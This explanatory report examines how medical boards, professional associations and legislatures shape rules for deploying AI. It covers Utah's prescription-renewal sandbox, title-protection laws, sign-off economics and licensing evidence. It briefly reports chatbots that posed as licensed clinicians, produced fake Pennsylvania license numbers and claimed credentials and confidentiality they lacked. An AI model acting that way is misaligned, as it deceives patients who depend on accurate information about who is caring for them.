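# How professional licensing bodies shape the rules for deploying AI

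## What licensing bodies are and how they can set rules for AI

In an April 20 letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state government to suspend a trial in which an AI system handles prescription renewals. The state's Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026).

A licensing body is a public or delegated authority that admits people to a profession, sets their duties and disciplines them. Medical boards do this for physicians, boards of accountancy for accountants, and courts and state bars for lawyers. AI systems can now produce much of what these professionals produce, such as a diagnosis, a contract or an analysis of a company's books. Licensing bodies therefore have a say in when a licensed human must approve an AI system's work, a question few of them expected to face.

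### Licenses and the people who grant them

A license is permission to do work that is otherwise illegal. In California, anyone who diagnoses, treats or prescribes for a physical or mental condition without a valid certificate commits an offense and can be fined or imprisoned, according to *AB 489 (Bonta)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and health titles. The rule applies to "any person", and lawyers can argue about whether a company practices medicine when its chatbot names a disease.

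Each license carries a scope of practice, meaning the tasks that the law lets its holders perform. Professions were arguing about who else may do these tasks long before software was a possibility, and legislatures change the scopes. Utah, for instance, has in recent years extended prescribing authority to nurse practitioners, psychologists, pharmacists and physician assistants. Doctronic, the company behind the renewal system, cited these changes in the proposal attached to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

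Physicians usually hold most of the seats on a medical board, bringing expertise but also a stake in its decisions. The Medical Board of California's *Board Members and Executive Staff* lists eight physicians and seven members of the public. In Florida, the governor appoints all fifteen members, and twelve must be physicians, according to the Florida Board of Medicine's *The Board of Medicine*. The Nevada Legislature's undated *Physician/Public Member Compositions of Medical Boards by State* lists Alabama and Louisiana as states where every member is a physician. Associations sometimes help choose members. Under the 2018 text of a Kentucky statute, the governor fills one seat from three names that the state's osteopathic association submits.

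A professional association, by contrast, speaks and lobbies for its members but cannot license anyone. The American Medical Association (AMA) is the best-known American example. In June 2026, its delegates adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool and never an autonomous decision-maker (American Medical Association, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Those policies do not bind hospitals or software companies. To get results, an association has to persuade someone with power. The American College of Physicians (2026) tried to do this in June, when it wrote to Utah's board on behalf of 163,000 internists and medical students and urged it to press for physician oversight of the renewal trial.

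Some organizations fall between the two types. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) has 69 member boards but does not itself license or discipline anyone, and it describes its policies as guidance to encourage consistency among the boards. In law the distinction is even less clear, because many states require every lawyer to join the state bar, and some of those bars both help discipline lawyers and speak for them.

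The boards get their authority from state legislatures. Each state has a medical practice act that defines the practice of medicine and delegates enforcement to a board, according to the FSMB's *Overview of State Medical Boards*. A legislature can also delegate less, or delegate to another body. Utah's medical board only advises the state's Division of Professional Licensing, and the legislature assigned a separate AI office to run a regulatory sandbox, in which the state waives specified rules for a company during a monitored trial. The head of the licensing division has to co-sign each waiver, but the medical board does not. By June 2026, Delaware, Kansas and Texas had also enacted sandboxes for health-care AI, and seven more states had bills pending, according to *AI and Healthcare Regulation in 2026* (Sherman, 2026), a talk in which an FSMB lawyer gave personal views.

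The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates products but does not license physicians. It decides whether a company may market a drug or medical device, including some software, nationwide for a stated use. An AI system that performs a physician's task could be classified as a product or as the practice of medicine, and the classification determines who decides whether it may be used. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Doctronic's executives consider their system part of the state-regulated practice of medicine, while some experts believe it falls under the FDA's authority. The FDA has signaled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

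### Five levers

The most direct way for a profession to shape AI deployment is to put duties on its own license holders. Texas law requires health-care providers to disclose their use of AI and practitioners to oversee it, according to the *2025 End of Session Report* (2025) from ANA-New York, a nurses' association. Such a rule needs no new authority over technology companies because the board already has power over the person using the tool. But when a company offers its system directly to the public, there may be no license holder to discipline. Whether a board can then regulate the tool itself is "a statutory question", as Sherman put it.

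Bans on unauthorized practice fill part of that gap. These bans forbid anyone without a license from performing tasks reserved to license holders, and a state can enforce them against people and companies outside the profession. In May 2026 Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, a chatbot company, to stop its bots from posing as licensed clinicians. Sherman reported that test bots had produced fake Pennsylvania license numbers on request. Nevada went further and barred AI from performing the roles of licensed mental health professionals.

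A ban on unlicensed practice can require human sign-off without mentioning it. If the law reserves a task for license holders, and only humans can hold licenses, then a human has to approve the output. Washington's medical commission is drafting a policy that affirms that only humans can hold licenses. In Utah's trial, both the ban and the rules on professional conduct could have blocked an AI system from authorizing prescription renewals. The state first had to promise not to enforce the ban against the company, and not to pursue the physicians named as prescribers for unprofessional conduct.

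Protected titles are a weaker tool because they restrict what a seller may call a product, not what the product does. Oregon's law is the standard example. Nurses there and elsewhere had grown anxious after a technology company announced a $9-an-hour AI program for work that nurses do at ten times the rate, Jefferson Public Radio (2025) reported. State representative Travis Nelson, a nurse, responded with a bill. In *Nurse Title Protections*, a handout for colleagues, he argued that Oregon protected the title "nurse" against individuals but not against technology. Legislators also discussed the risk that patients would be confused, according to Nieubuurt's *HB 2748 Staff Measure Summary* (2025).

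Oregon's final law bars AI from using eight titles and their abbreviations, including registered nurse, nurse practitioner and certified nursing assistant, but not the word "nurse" alone. The Senate's amendments, printed in the Oregon Legislative Assembly's *House Bill 2748* (2025), substituted this list for broader wording that covered "nurse" and any similar title. *Will AI Be Your New Doctor?*, by the law firm Cooley, describes the law in those broader terms. BillTrack50's *OR HB2748* (2025) shows that the bill became law in July 2025 with the same eight titles and took effect on January 1, 2026. Under that wording, a company may not sell an "AI registered nurse", but the new section does not stop it from selling an "AI nurse" or giving the same software a name that doesn't mention nursing.

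Associations also draft statutes and lobby for them, and this fourth lever can strengthen the others. The California Medical Association and a state council of the Service Employees International Union sponsored Assembly Bill 489, which bars AI products from implying that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. The bill covers a product's behavior as well as its advertising, and each use of a forbidden term is a separate violation. It also lets health licensing boards seek court orders against the companies that develop or deploy the system, which settles Sherman's statutory question for this one kind of conduct. The state medical board also supported the bill. According to the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025), the Assembly passed it 79 to 0, the Senate committee knew of no opposition, and the governor approved it in October 2025. Few people would defend a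 chatbot that pretends to be a doctor, so the vote is weak evidence of how associations fare when a bill would cost somebody money.

They have plenty to lobby on. Legislators introduced more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and 33 had become law in 22 states by the end of July, according to *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (Tanner, 2026).

Payment rules can determine whether clinics use AI, even without forbidding it. If insurers pay only for work that a physician has signed, a clinic may be legally allowed to use an autonomous system (one whose output takes effect without a human deciding the individual case) but unable to afford it. US clinics can bill for autonomous eye screening because it has its own code in the billing code set that the AMA maintains.

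States have also regulated insurers' use of AI. In June 2025, Nebraska became the latest of six states to require that a physician or other qualified professional review a claim before an insurer rejects it, Cooley found. Most of these laws still let insurers use AI to speed up approvals, so the required review guards only against wrongful refusals. The AMA's delegates want the same protection adopted more widely and oppose "autonomous or semiautonomous AI systems" as substitutes for physician review of coverage, Pierce reported in *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*. A check on refusals benefits patients, and it also benefits physicians, who lose income when an insurer declines to pay.

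### The ladder of human sign-off

Rules that keep a human involved vary widely in what they require of that person. Under human sign-off, a licensed person must approve an AI output before it takes effect or soon afterwards. Under lighter arrangements, people check only a random share of outputs, or check none unless a problem surfaces. To compare the workloads, suppose for illustration that a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and that a proper review of each takes three minutes.

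| Arrangement | When a licensed human looks | Reviews per day | Human time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-case review | Before each output takes effect | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| Review soon after the act | Shortly after each output takes effect | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| Sampled review, at 5–10% | Later, on a random share | 50–100 | 2.5–5 hours |
| No routine review | Only after a complaint or a referral | None scheduled | None scheduled |

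Fifty hours of review is a little over six people working eight-hour days. Reviewing after the act takes just as long, but it removes the wait and lets mistakes take effect first. How much that matters depends on whether someone can undo them. A physician who spots a bad 90-day renewal the next morning can usually stop it after a dose or two, but a lawyer who finds that the AI missed a filing deadline may have no remedy.

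Sampling greatly reduces reviewers' work, but it is much better at measuring how often a system fails than at catching individual errors. Suppose five of the day's 1,000 outputs are wrong. A reviewer who checks 5 percent of the outputs and recognizes every error will find about one error every four days and miss the other 95 percent. If one day's 50 checks turn up no errors, the reviewer can be 95 percent confident that the error rate is no higher than about 6 percent. After a month of such checks (1,500 in total), that limit falls to about 0.2 percent. This precision depends on the number of outputs checked and hardly at all on the share. A system with 100,000 outputs a day would need more than 600 full-time reviewers to check every output, but 50 daily checks would measure its error rate about as well as they did for the smaller system.

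If each review takes 20 seconds instead of the assumed three minutes, one person can approve all 1,000 outputs in under six hours, and every output will still carry a signature. If a rule requires approval but doesn't specify what the reviewer must do, whoever pays the reviewers will decide.

A regulator can also reduce the amount of human review it requires as evidence accumulates. Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, review those for the next 1,000 patients afterwards, and then check 5 to 10 percent each month. The state has since made the first step stricter by requiring review of 250 prescriptions within each group of medications, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A licensed physician's name stays on the prescription at every stage, but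 in the later stages it is there because physicians set the protocol that the system follows, so it doesn't prove that the physician looked at the case. Physicians still spend time on cases in the later stages because the system must refer complex or conflicting ones to them. If it handled 1,000 cases a day and referred one in ten, physicians would have to make 100 full decisions a day in addition to checking the sample.

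### Three views of the rules

One view is that sign-off rules protect the public, because a trained person catches the AI's mistakes and is accountable for any that get through. A second is that they protect the people and firms already licensed to do the work, and lead to higher prices and longer waits for the public. A third is that any system shown to do a task well should have the authority to do it, whether or not a human signs off.

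Real organizations do not always keep to one of these. The AMA's delegates want AI to remain assistive, but in October 2026 the AMA also published a framework under which AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*).

Much of the disagreement is about facts, such as whether a licensed reviewer improves the AI's answer, whether the strictest rules fall on the most dangerous tasks or on those a profession already controls, and whether the signature on an output that turns out to be wrong helps the injured person get redress. People also disagree about what a reviewer could contribute once the AI is better at the task, who should judge the evidence for a system, and how good that evidence has to be. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, gave Tanner's readers the example of an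 algorithm that detects sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked whether 95 percent accuracy is enough, or 80, or 70. "We don't know the answer to these questions," Anderson said.

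## The case that human sign-off protects the public

People who defend sign-off rules as protection start from the premise that clients usually can't judge expert work, which was a problem long before AI. A patient who recovers may have had a good doctor or a mild illness. A badly drafted contract causes no trouble until somebody disputes it, and the investors who rely on an audit never see the auditor at work.

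### From hidden quality to a named human

In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can break down when buyers can't judge quality. His main example was used cars. Sellers know which cars are bad and buyers don't, so buyers offer what an average car is worth. That price is too low for people with good cars, who keep them. The average car on sale gets worse, buyers offer less, and in the extreme case trade stops. Akerlof listed the licensing of doctors, lawyers and barbers among the practices that reduce this uncertainty about quality.

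Careless advisers can drive careful ones out of the market when clients can't tell them apart. Suppose half of all advisers do careful work, which is worth $300 to a client and costs $220 to provide. The other half do careless work, which is worth $100 and costs $60. A client who can't tell which is which will pay at most the average value, $200. Careful advisers would lose $20 on every job at that price, so they leave, and clients who realize this pay no more than $100. If the state bars the careless advisers, clients will pay up to $300 and the careful ones return. Each job is then worth $80 more than it costs, compared with $40 for a careless job.

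Hayne Leland turned this reasoning into a theory of minimum standards in *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979). A minimum is most likely to help when clients care a lot about quality, keep buying when prices rise, and place little value on bad work, and when good work costs little more to provide than bad. Surgery fits most of these conditions, but routine work fits them less well because some people would rather have the $100 service than none. Leland also warned that a profession allowed to set its own minimum will probably set it too high.

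Clients face the same problem with AI. A chatbot's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones, and someone who couldn't judge a lawyer's advice can't judge a chatbot's legal advice either. This shows that somebody competent should vouch for the work, but supporters of human sign-off need two further claims to show that this should be a licensed human.

The first argument is about accountability. A license holder has passed examinations, has to explain decisions to a board when asked, and can lose a livelihood over bad ones. When an AI system makes a mistake, a company can be fined, but the system has no career to lose. Michael Massey, a resident physician in Maryland, objected to a think tank's proposal to license AI systems on these grounds: "It doesn't seem like there would be any accountability." He is quoted in *Healthcare workers warn*, an article by the American Federation of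 Teachers, a union that also represents nurses and physicians. The argument assumes that boards and courts do pursue the people who sign, which the rules themselves don't guarantee.

The other claim is that real cases contain facts that never reach the record. Massey described a patient whose dementia had progressed further than anyone had recognized. During the visit, Massey realized the patient had missed several appointments, arranged a follow-up within weeks and began looking for more support. Software could have found the missed appointments in a scheduling system, so the decline is the better example. A chart contains only what an earlier clinician noticed and wrote down. Nurses make a similar point about small changes in a patient's condition that don't yet appear in measurements.

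These steps lead to a decision by a named human who can consider information outside the file, has shown competence to an examiner, and faces consequences for mistakes.

### What the view's holders say now

The AMA adopted part of this argument as policy in November 2026, stating that no AI system can hold a physician's license. In a release titled *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, it drew "a clear line" between AI as a support tool and the practice of medicine. Members had been pressing the matter for months. According to an AMA committee report, resolutions before the June meeting included one to prohibit AI from practicing medicine independently and another on AI's scope of practice.

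If states followed the policy, they would still require human sign-off on any task the law reserves for physicians. The policy came weeks after the AMA framework that Bruce described, under which AI can earn clinical authority through evidence. The two positions are compatible if a system is allowed to take over tasks while a licensed physician stays responsible for them, but then "authority" doesn't include the power to decide alone.

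The fullest statement of the physicians' case is AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026), a framework that the association published in August with the Digital Medicine Society, a nonprofit that promotes digital health. The two organizations convened people from medicine, health systems, government, technology companies and the patient community to draft it, according to AMA's *Defining the physician’s role in the digital and AI era of medicine*. It sets out five responsibilities that physicians should keep however the technology develops:

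- preserving trust through human connection
- exercising and promoting clinical judgment
- leading changes in medical practice
- overseeing the responsible use of technology
- advancing the profession, which includes training its next generation

The framework defends less of physicians' current work than the November headlines suggest. It says that its aim is not to preserve every task physicians perform today, and that some clinical work will likely move to other professionals, patients and technology. It would keep physicians responsible for weighing risks and fitting decisions to each patient's circumstances and goals. It argues that patients will still need the "synthesis, discernment, and accountability that technology alone cannot" provide. There is an argument behind the claim about accountability. However, the framework cites no tests of AI systems' synthesis or discernment, although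 researchers can measure both.

The drafters also give physicians a central role in defining which responsibilities stay physician-led and where human oversight "remains essential". They reason that a person who has treated thousands of patients knows where a tool is likely to fail. But physicians also have a stake in what is decided, which is the situation Leland warned about.

In *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, Owens (2026) quoted John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, as saying that "physicians have to be in the loop" today, and that few people with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Whyte was also responding to former White House adviser Zeke Emanuel and his co-authors, who argued in an opinion article in the medical journal *JAMA* that AI is or soon will be better than doctors at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis, and that keeping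 humans in the loop may make outcomes worse. Whyte replied that simply performing a diagnostic test is not the practice of medicine, which is "an art". His reply defends the physician's role but also narrows it, because if a test alone isn't medicine, it is harder to explain why a physician must approve the result.

The American College of Physicians (ACP) reaches a similar position through professional ethics. ACP (2026) announced a position paper in August saying AI should support the patient-physician relationship. One of its four positions is that AI should "respect and promote — not replace" a physician's independent judgment, as listed in RheumNow's *ACP Position Statements on the Ethics of AI in Medical Practice* (2026). The college calls AI "augmented" intelligence and took the same stance in 2024, according to Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026). The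 term assumes that AI has a supporting role. Five other physician organizations, including the AMA and the American College of Surgeons, joined the college in October to issue ACP's *Statement from leading physician organizations on the role of augmented intelligence* (2026).

The college treats deskilling, in which people lose a skill because they rely on a machine for it, as an ethical problem as well as a training problem. A physician who can no longer reach a diagnosis alone can't independently judge the machine's. The AMA's drafters make the same connection when they ask the profession to preserve the expertise that oversight requires. Supporters of human sign-off therefore have a reason to keep physicians doing work that AI could do, even where the AI is accurate. The *JAMA* article also cites deskilling but draws the opposite conclusion, that the reviewer will have less and less to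 contribute as physicians' skills decline and AI improves.

Unions also object to how hospitals would use autonomous AI if it were allowed. Vicky Byrd, who heads the Montana Nurses Association, told the AFT that hospitals would treat licensed AI as "one more reason not to invest in safe staffing", especially where they serve rural or marginalized people. Massey expects that fewer doctors would choose primary care if AI took over its routine visits, which would worsen the shortage. Massey also doubts that patients or insurers would save money, because companies could design the systems to bill as much as possible for every visit. These are predictions, and the article offers no data for them. They also concern jobs, but they could still be right, since a hospital that replaces nurses with software to save money could harm patients as well as nurses. The case is weakest for people who have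 no clinician to see, because they have to choose between the AI and waiting, and a promise to recruit more nurses won't get them care soon.

Consumer groups have focused on deception. In June 2025 the Consumer Federation of America and about twenty other organizations filed a complaint with federal and state authorities about "therapist" chatbots on Character.AI and Meta platforms. They alleged that the bots engaged in unlicensed practice, claimed credentials they didn't have and promised confidentiality the companies' terms didn't provide. A licensed therapist who did this could lose their license. Consumer groups have no professional income to protect, so their support is some evidence that the concern isn't only about market share. But a ban on false credentials would address most of the complaint without requiring a human to approve each answer.

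### Evidence that licensing has improved care

The best historical evidence comes from childbirth. Midwives attended a large share of American births in the early twentieth century, and many had no formal training. States and cities began requiring midwives to have licenses at different times between 1900 and 1940. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, 2020) compared the change in maternal deaths in places that had introduced a requirement with the change over the same years in places that had not. Requiring a license reduced maternal mortality by roughly 7 percent. In a place with 800 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, which was within the normal range at the time, that would mean 56 fewer deaths per 100,000 births.

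The comparison rules out explanations that affected the whole country at once, such as better medicines, but it is less able to rule out local reforms that arrived together with the licensing laws. The result is still plausible, because a leading cause of maternal death was infections that a basic course could teach midwives to prevent by keeping their hands and instruments clean. For the same reason, the result mainly shows the value of a basic standard that keeps out untrained people, and it doesn't show how much a stricter one would add.

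David Chan and Yiqun Chen tested whether longer training matters in *The Productivity of Professions* (2022). They compared nurse practitioners with physicians in 44 Veterans Health Administration emergency departments, where nurse practitioners could treat patients without a physician's supervision. Staff may send harder cases to physicians, which would bias a simple comparison. Chan and Chen therefore used the number of nurse practitioners on duty when a patient arrived, which affects the patient's chance of seeing one but should have little to do with how sick the patient is.

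Nurse practitioners kept patients in the department 11 percent longer on average than physicians did, and their patients had 20 percent more preventable hospital stays in the following 30 days. The gap was wider for complex cases and narrower for experienced nurse practitioners, which supports the physicians' claim that their training helps most when a case is difficult. But relying on titles is risky, because performance differed more within each profession than between the two. When Chan and Chen compared a randomly chosen nurse practitioner with a randomly chosen physician, the nurse practitioner did better 38 percent of the time.

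Both groups in the study held licenses, so it can't show the effect of licensing itself. But together with the midwifery result, it is good evidence that who treats a patient can matter a great deal, and that the state can sometimes improve care by controlling who provides it.

### From screening people to checking machines

The midwives and physicians in these studies did the work themselves, so none of this evidence is about sign-off. Under a sign-off rule, the machine does the work and the license holder judges the result. A person who is good at reaching diagnoses can still be poor at spotting the one wrong diagnosis among fifty plausible ones, particularly late in a shift.

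Licensing worked in the midwifery study because the state screened whoever delivered the baby. If an AI system now does the work, the closest equivalent is to test that system, so taken literally, the study supports testing rather than sign-off. In the emergency department study, Chan and Chen compared physicians with unsupervised nurse practitioners, but sign-off most resembles a physician approving a nurse practitioner's decisions. To support sign-off, a study would have to show that the physician's approval improved those decisions.

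Whether review helps depends on how often the AI is wrong, as well as on the reviewer. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60 percent of the AI's errors but also changes 2 percent of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, the reviewer fixes 30 and introduces 19, a net gain of 11 correct answers. If a better system makes only 10 errors, the same reviewer fixes 6 and introduces about 20. With these invented rates, and with all errors equally harmful, review does more harm than good once the AI's error rate falls below about 3.2 percent. A reviewer who rarely overrules correct answers would still help at much lower error rates. Measuring the real rates requires trials that compare the AI alone with the AI plus a reviewer, because a license doesn't certify how often its holder will correct the AI's errors or overrule its correct answers.

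The professions partly accept this. The AMA wants medical schools to teach the limits of AI tools and how to interpret their output, according to the AMA's *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The ACP holds that physicians and trainees have a duty to develop new competencies in using AI. If physicians need new training to use these tools well, a license granted before that training existed is weak evidence that its holder can check them. Pierce reported that the AMA also wants AI tools to cite their evidence and explain their answers, which would give a reviewer something to check besides the conclusion.

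Supporters of human sign-off can fairly reply that catching errors is only part of what the human does. A physician can also ask a question the system didn't ask, notice that a patient hasn't understood, and refuse to go ahead. A trial that gives the AI and the physician the same written case leaves all of this out, because someone has already chosen which facts to include. Test scores also cover only the cases in the test, while professionals are responsible for whatever cases they face, including those no test designer thought of. When the evidence is thin on both sides, it is reasonable to keep the arrangement with a long record and require evidence for the new one before adopting it, especially where a mistake can kill.

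The argument that a human signer adds information is strongest when the signer meets the client. A physician who examines the patient before accepting the AI's suggestion may bring in facts that the AI never had. If the physician only reviews the same chart the AI used, the case for the signature rests on catching errors and on accountability. A rule that requires only a signature allows either practice. To protect the public in the way this argument claims, a rule would have to require the signer to see the patient when the facts may be incomplete and to take enough time to form an independent judgment before signing. It would also have to give the signer the authority to refuse.

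## The case that sign-off rules protect incumbents

A rule that requires a signature but no real review is hard to explain as protection for the public. Critics of licensing think the simpler explanation is that the rule earns money for the people who sign. They expect incumbents, the people and firms already licensed to do work that AI could do, to ask for such rules and often get them.

### How a small group gets the rules it wants

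In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman observed that the people who ask legislatures to license an occupation are usually its members and seldom its customers. People earn their living from one trade and buy from hundreds, so they follow the rules on their own trade far more closely. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) extended the point to regulation in general, arguing that industries usually get the regulation they want and that it mainly benefits them.

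Suppose a sign-off rule costs each of a million clients $20 a year, and the money goes to 1,000 practitioners. Each practitioner gains $20,000 a year, enough to justify paying association dues and driving to a hearing. A client who took an afternoon off work to oppose the rule would lose more in wages than the rule costs them in a year. Legislators therefore hear mostly from practitioners, even though the clients together lose as much as the practitioners gain, and more if the price leads some clients to go without the service.

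Control of a licensing body can make this advantage last. Where practitioners hold most of the seats, as on Florida's medical board, they help decide who may join the profession and what counts as practicing it. Friedman thought American physicians had kept their numbers down through the AMA's influence over which medical schools qualified.

Limiting the number of license holders protects their incomes only while people do the work. One AI system can handle a huge number of cases, so a profession could admit nobody new and still lose its business to AI. A mandatory signature prevents that because every output then takes some of a license holder's time.

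### What a signature adds to the price

Suppose an AI system produces a document for 5 cents, and the law requires a professional whose time costs $120 an hour to spend ten minutes reviewing it. The review costs $20, so the seller must charge at least $20.05 to break even, about 400 times what the AI's work costs. If the AI becomes ten times cheaper, the client saves less than 5 cents. Reviewing a million such documents a year would provide full-time work for about 83 signers and cost clients $20 million. If the law instead required review of a random 5 percent, the minimum price would be $1.05.

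The $20 may still be well spent. If the AI makes a serious error in one document in 100 and the reviewer catches 60 percent of them, clients pay about $3,300 for each error caught. That is a low price for catching a missed cancer, but a high one for correcting a clause that will never matter. If the AI improves to one error in 1,000, the price of catching each error rises to about $33,000, while the minimum price of the document hardly changes. A rule with no provision for revision can therefore be good value at first and poor value later.

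A profession that cared only about its income would prefer keeping AI out altogether to a sign-off rule. If a document that used to take a professional an hour now takes a ten-minute review, clients would have to buy six times as many documents for the profession to sell the same number of hours. Such a profession would therefore ask for sign-off only when it couldn't keep AI out.

### What licensing does to prices and quality

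*Consumer Protection in an Online World* (Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues, 2020) uses data on more than a million requests for quotes on a US website for home services such as painting and interior design. Professionals could upload proof of a license, but the site typically took about six days to verify it and display a badge, so Farronato and colleagues could compare the same professional's chances of being hired shortly before and after the badge appeared. The badge made no detectable difference, while a first customer review raised the chances. In a separate survey of people who had recently bought such services, fewer than 1 percent put licensing among their top three reasons for choosing someone.

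Customers who ignore licenses might still benefit from them if the law keeps bad workers out, so the researchers also compared states and occupations with stricter and looser requirements. Where the requirements were stricter, fewer professionals bid for each job and prices were higher, but customers gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the site again. In the version published in 2024, Farronato and colleagues again found higher prices and no increase in satisfaction.

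The comparison between states is weaker than the one based on the badge, because strict states may differ from lenient ones in ways the researchers couldn't measure. They also warn that ratings miss dangers customers can't see and mistakes that are serious but very rare. A homeowner notices crooked tiles but perhaps not unsafe wiring, and patients are even less able to judge their care. The finding on quality therefore transfers poorly to medicine, while the one on prices transfers more easily because it requires only that fewer competitors means higher prices.

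Farronato and colleagues also reviewed earlier studies of dentists, physicians, accountants and other occupations. Most found that stricter requirements had no effect on quality or made it worse. These findings are compatible with the fall in maternal deaths after states began licensing midwives, because those laws introduced a basic standard rather than tightening an existing one.

*A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States* (Kleiner and Soltas, 2023) estimates the gains and losses from licensing by comparing workers in states that license an occupation with similar workers in states that don't. According to Clement (2020), in *The (negative) value of a job license*, an early version of the study found that licensing raised wages by 15 percent and reduced employment in the occupation by 29 percent. Clients were willing to pay more for licensed work, but only enough to cover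 80 percent of the price increase. Licensing reduced the occupation's surplus, the value that workers and clients together get from it beyond what it costs them, by about 12 percent.

Workers bore 70 percent of that loss, which complicates the claim that licensing enriches license holders. They earn more once licensed, but many give up years of wages to qualify. A new sign-off rule would treat incumbents better than a new license does, because they have already paid for their training and would get the extra work at no further cost. The estimates are also of little use for medicine and law, because every state licenses physicians and lawyers and Kleiner and Soltas had no unlicensed state to compare.

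### The dental board that went after teeth whiteners

Dentists in North Carolina began whitening teeth in the 1990s, and by 2003 people without dental licenses were doing it for less. Dentists complained to the state's dental board, mostly about the low prices and rarely about harm to customers, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. Federal Trade Commission* (2015). Six of the board's eight members were practicing dentists elected by the state's dentists. Eight of the ten people who served on the board during the dispute had earned substantial fees from whitening.

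A dentist ran the board's investigation, and neither the hygienist nor the consumer member took part. Starting in 2006, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering teeth-whitening businesses and their suppliers to stop, many of them with a warning that unlicensed dentistry is a crime. It also told mall operators that whitening kiosks were breaking the law and advised them to consider expelling violators. After these warnings, the nondentists left the market.

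The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, charged the board with unfair competition in 2010. The FTC rejected the board's safety argument, citing "a wealth of evidence" that nondentists could whiten teeth safely. The board's main defense was that it was a state agency, and federal antitrust law generally exempts a state's own acts.

The Supreme Court rejected that defense by six votes to three. When active members of an occupation control the board that regulates it, the board is immune only if the state actively supervises what it does. The supervisor must review the substance of a decision, have the power to veto or change it, and not compete in the same market. Having the power to step in does not count as supervision if the state doesn't use it. The justices reasoned that professional standards and self-interest can blend in ways that are hard to notice even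 for the people concerned, and they did not accuse the dentists of bad faith.

An AI company could use this ruling against a board that acted alone. North Carolina's legislature wrote its dental law before teeth whitening was a business, and the board decided for itself that the law covered it. Many medical practice acts are older than medical chatbots. If a board controlled by practicing physicians decided that its act covered a chatbot and ordered the company to stop without review by an outside official, the board would probably have no immunity. The company would still have to show that the order unreasonably restrained competition, and evidence that the chatbot had hurt people would help the board. A board could reduce its risk by asking a court for an injunction or having a state official review the order first.

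Other professional bodies saw that the case affected them, and the American Dental Association, the California Optometric Association and the North Carolina State Bar all filed briefs supporting the board. But the ruling leaves state legislation exempt from antitrust law, along with the rules a state supreme court makes when it acts as a legislator, as courts do for lawyers. The dental board got into trouble because it acted without the legislature, so a profession that can win a vote there has much less to fear from the FTC.

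### The sedation machine that anesthesiologists opposed

Johnson & Johnson's Sedasys machine gave patients propofol, a fast-acting sedative, during colonoscopies and similar examinations. It was much simpler than today's AI. It tracked the patient's oxygen, breathing, heart rate and blood pressure, prompted the patient to squeeze a handset, and reduced or stopped the drug when it detected signs of trouble. Propofol's label allowed only people trained in general anesthesia to give the drug, but the machine would have let other clinicians use it. *Sedasys, a robotic anesthesiologist* (Tobe) put the cost at about $150 per procedure, compared with $600 to $2,000 for an anesthesiologist.

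Anesthesiologists had a growing business to defend. *Developments in procedural sedation for adults*, a review, reports that the share of US outpatient colonoscopies involving anesthesia services rose from 16.7 percent in 2006 to 58.1 percent in 2015, at considerable expense and with minimal effect on measures of quality. Anesthesiologists lobbied against Sedasys and argued that putting someone to sleep is an art, according to *Healthcare innovation threatens anesthesiologists* (2015), a New Pittsburgh Courier article based on a Washington Post story.

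In May 2009 an FDA advisory panel on anesthesiology devices voted 8 to 2 to recommend conditional approval of Johnson & Johnson's computer-assisted anesthesia device, but the FDA rejected it in 2010. The American Society of Anesthesiologists, which had raised objections at the panel meeting, supported the rejection and cited a lack of safety data, according to *ASA Responds to FDA's Rejection of Johnson & Johnson's Computer-Assisted Anesthesia Device* in Becker's ASC Review. The FDA then asked for data from a control group that included anesthesiologists. Johnson & Johnson complained that the agency had never mentioned this before, according to *Johnson & Johnson and FDA Clash Over Rejection of Sedative*, also in Becker's ASC Review.

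The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) gives reasons based on patient safety, not anyone's income. In the company's trial, clinicians gave some patients propofol through Sedasys and others the usual combination of sedatives. Colonoscopy patients on Sedasys spent less time short of oxygen, and Sedasys patients recovered faster. But they were more likely to slip into deeper sedation than intended, and nobody had tested whether the company's training would prepare other clinicians to rescue them.

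The FDA approved the machine in May 2013 on the condition that an anesthesia provider be immediately available wherever it was used. Johnson & Johnson agreed to run two further studies that might allow the agency to drop the condition. One provider could presumably cover several rooms, which was much cheaper than having one at every bedside. But the condition ruled out clinics with no anesthesia provider on site, where the machine might have saved the most money.

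Johnson & Johnson launched Sedasys in October 2014 and gave up on it in March 2016. The US National Science Foundation's *Case study* found no market demand, and attributed this to the anesthesiologists' opposition as well as the machine's limits. *Recent advances in intravenous anesthesia and anesthetics* attributes the failure to the product. Sedasys could lower the dose by itself but not raise it, it was too slow for clinics that do many short procedures, and it could provide only moderate sedation, which satisfied neither patients nor doctors. The company was also restructuring its medical device business at the time, according to AORN's *Ethicon Pulling Sedasys Anesthesia System*.

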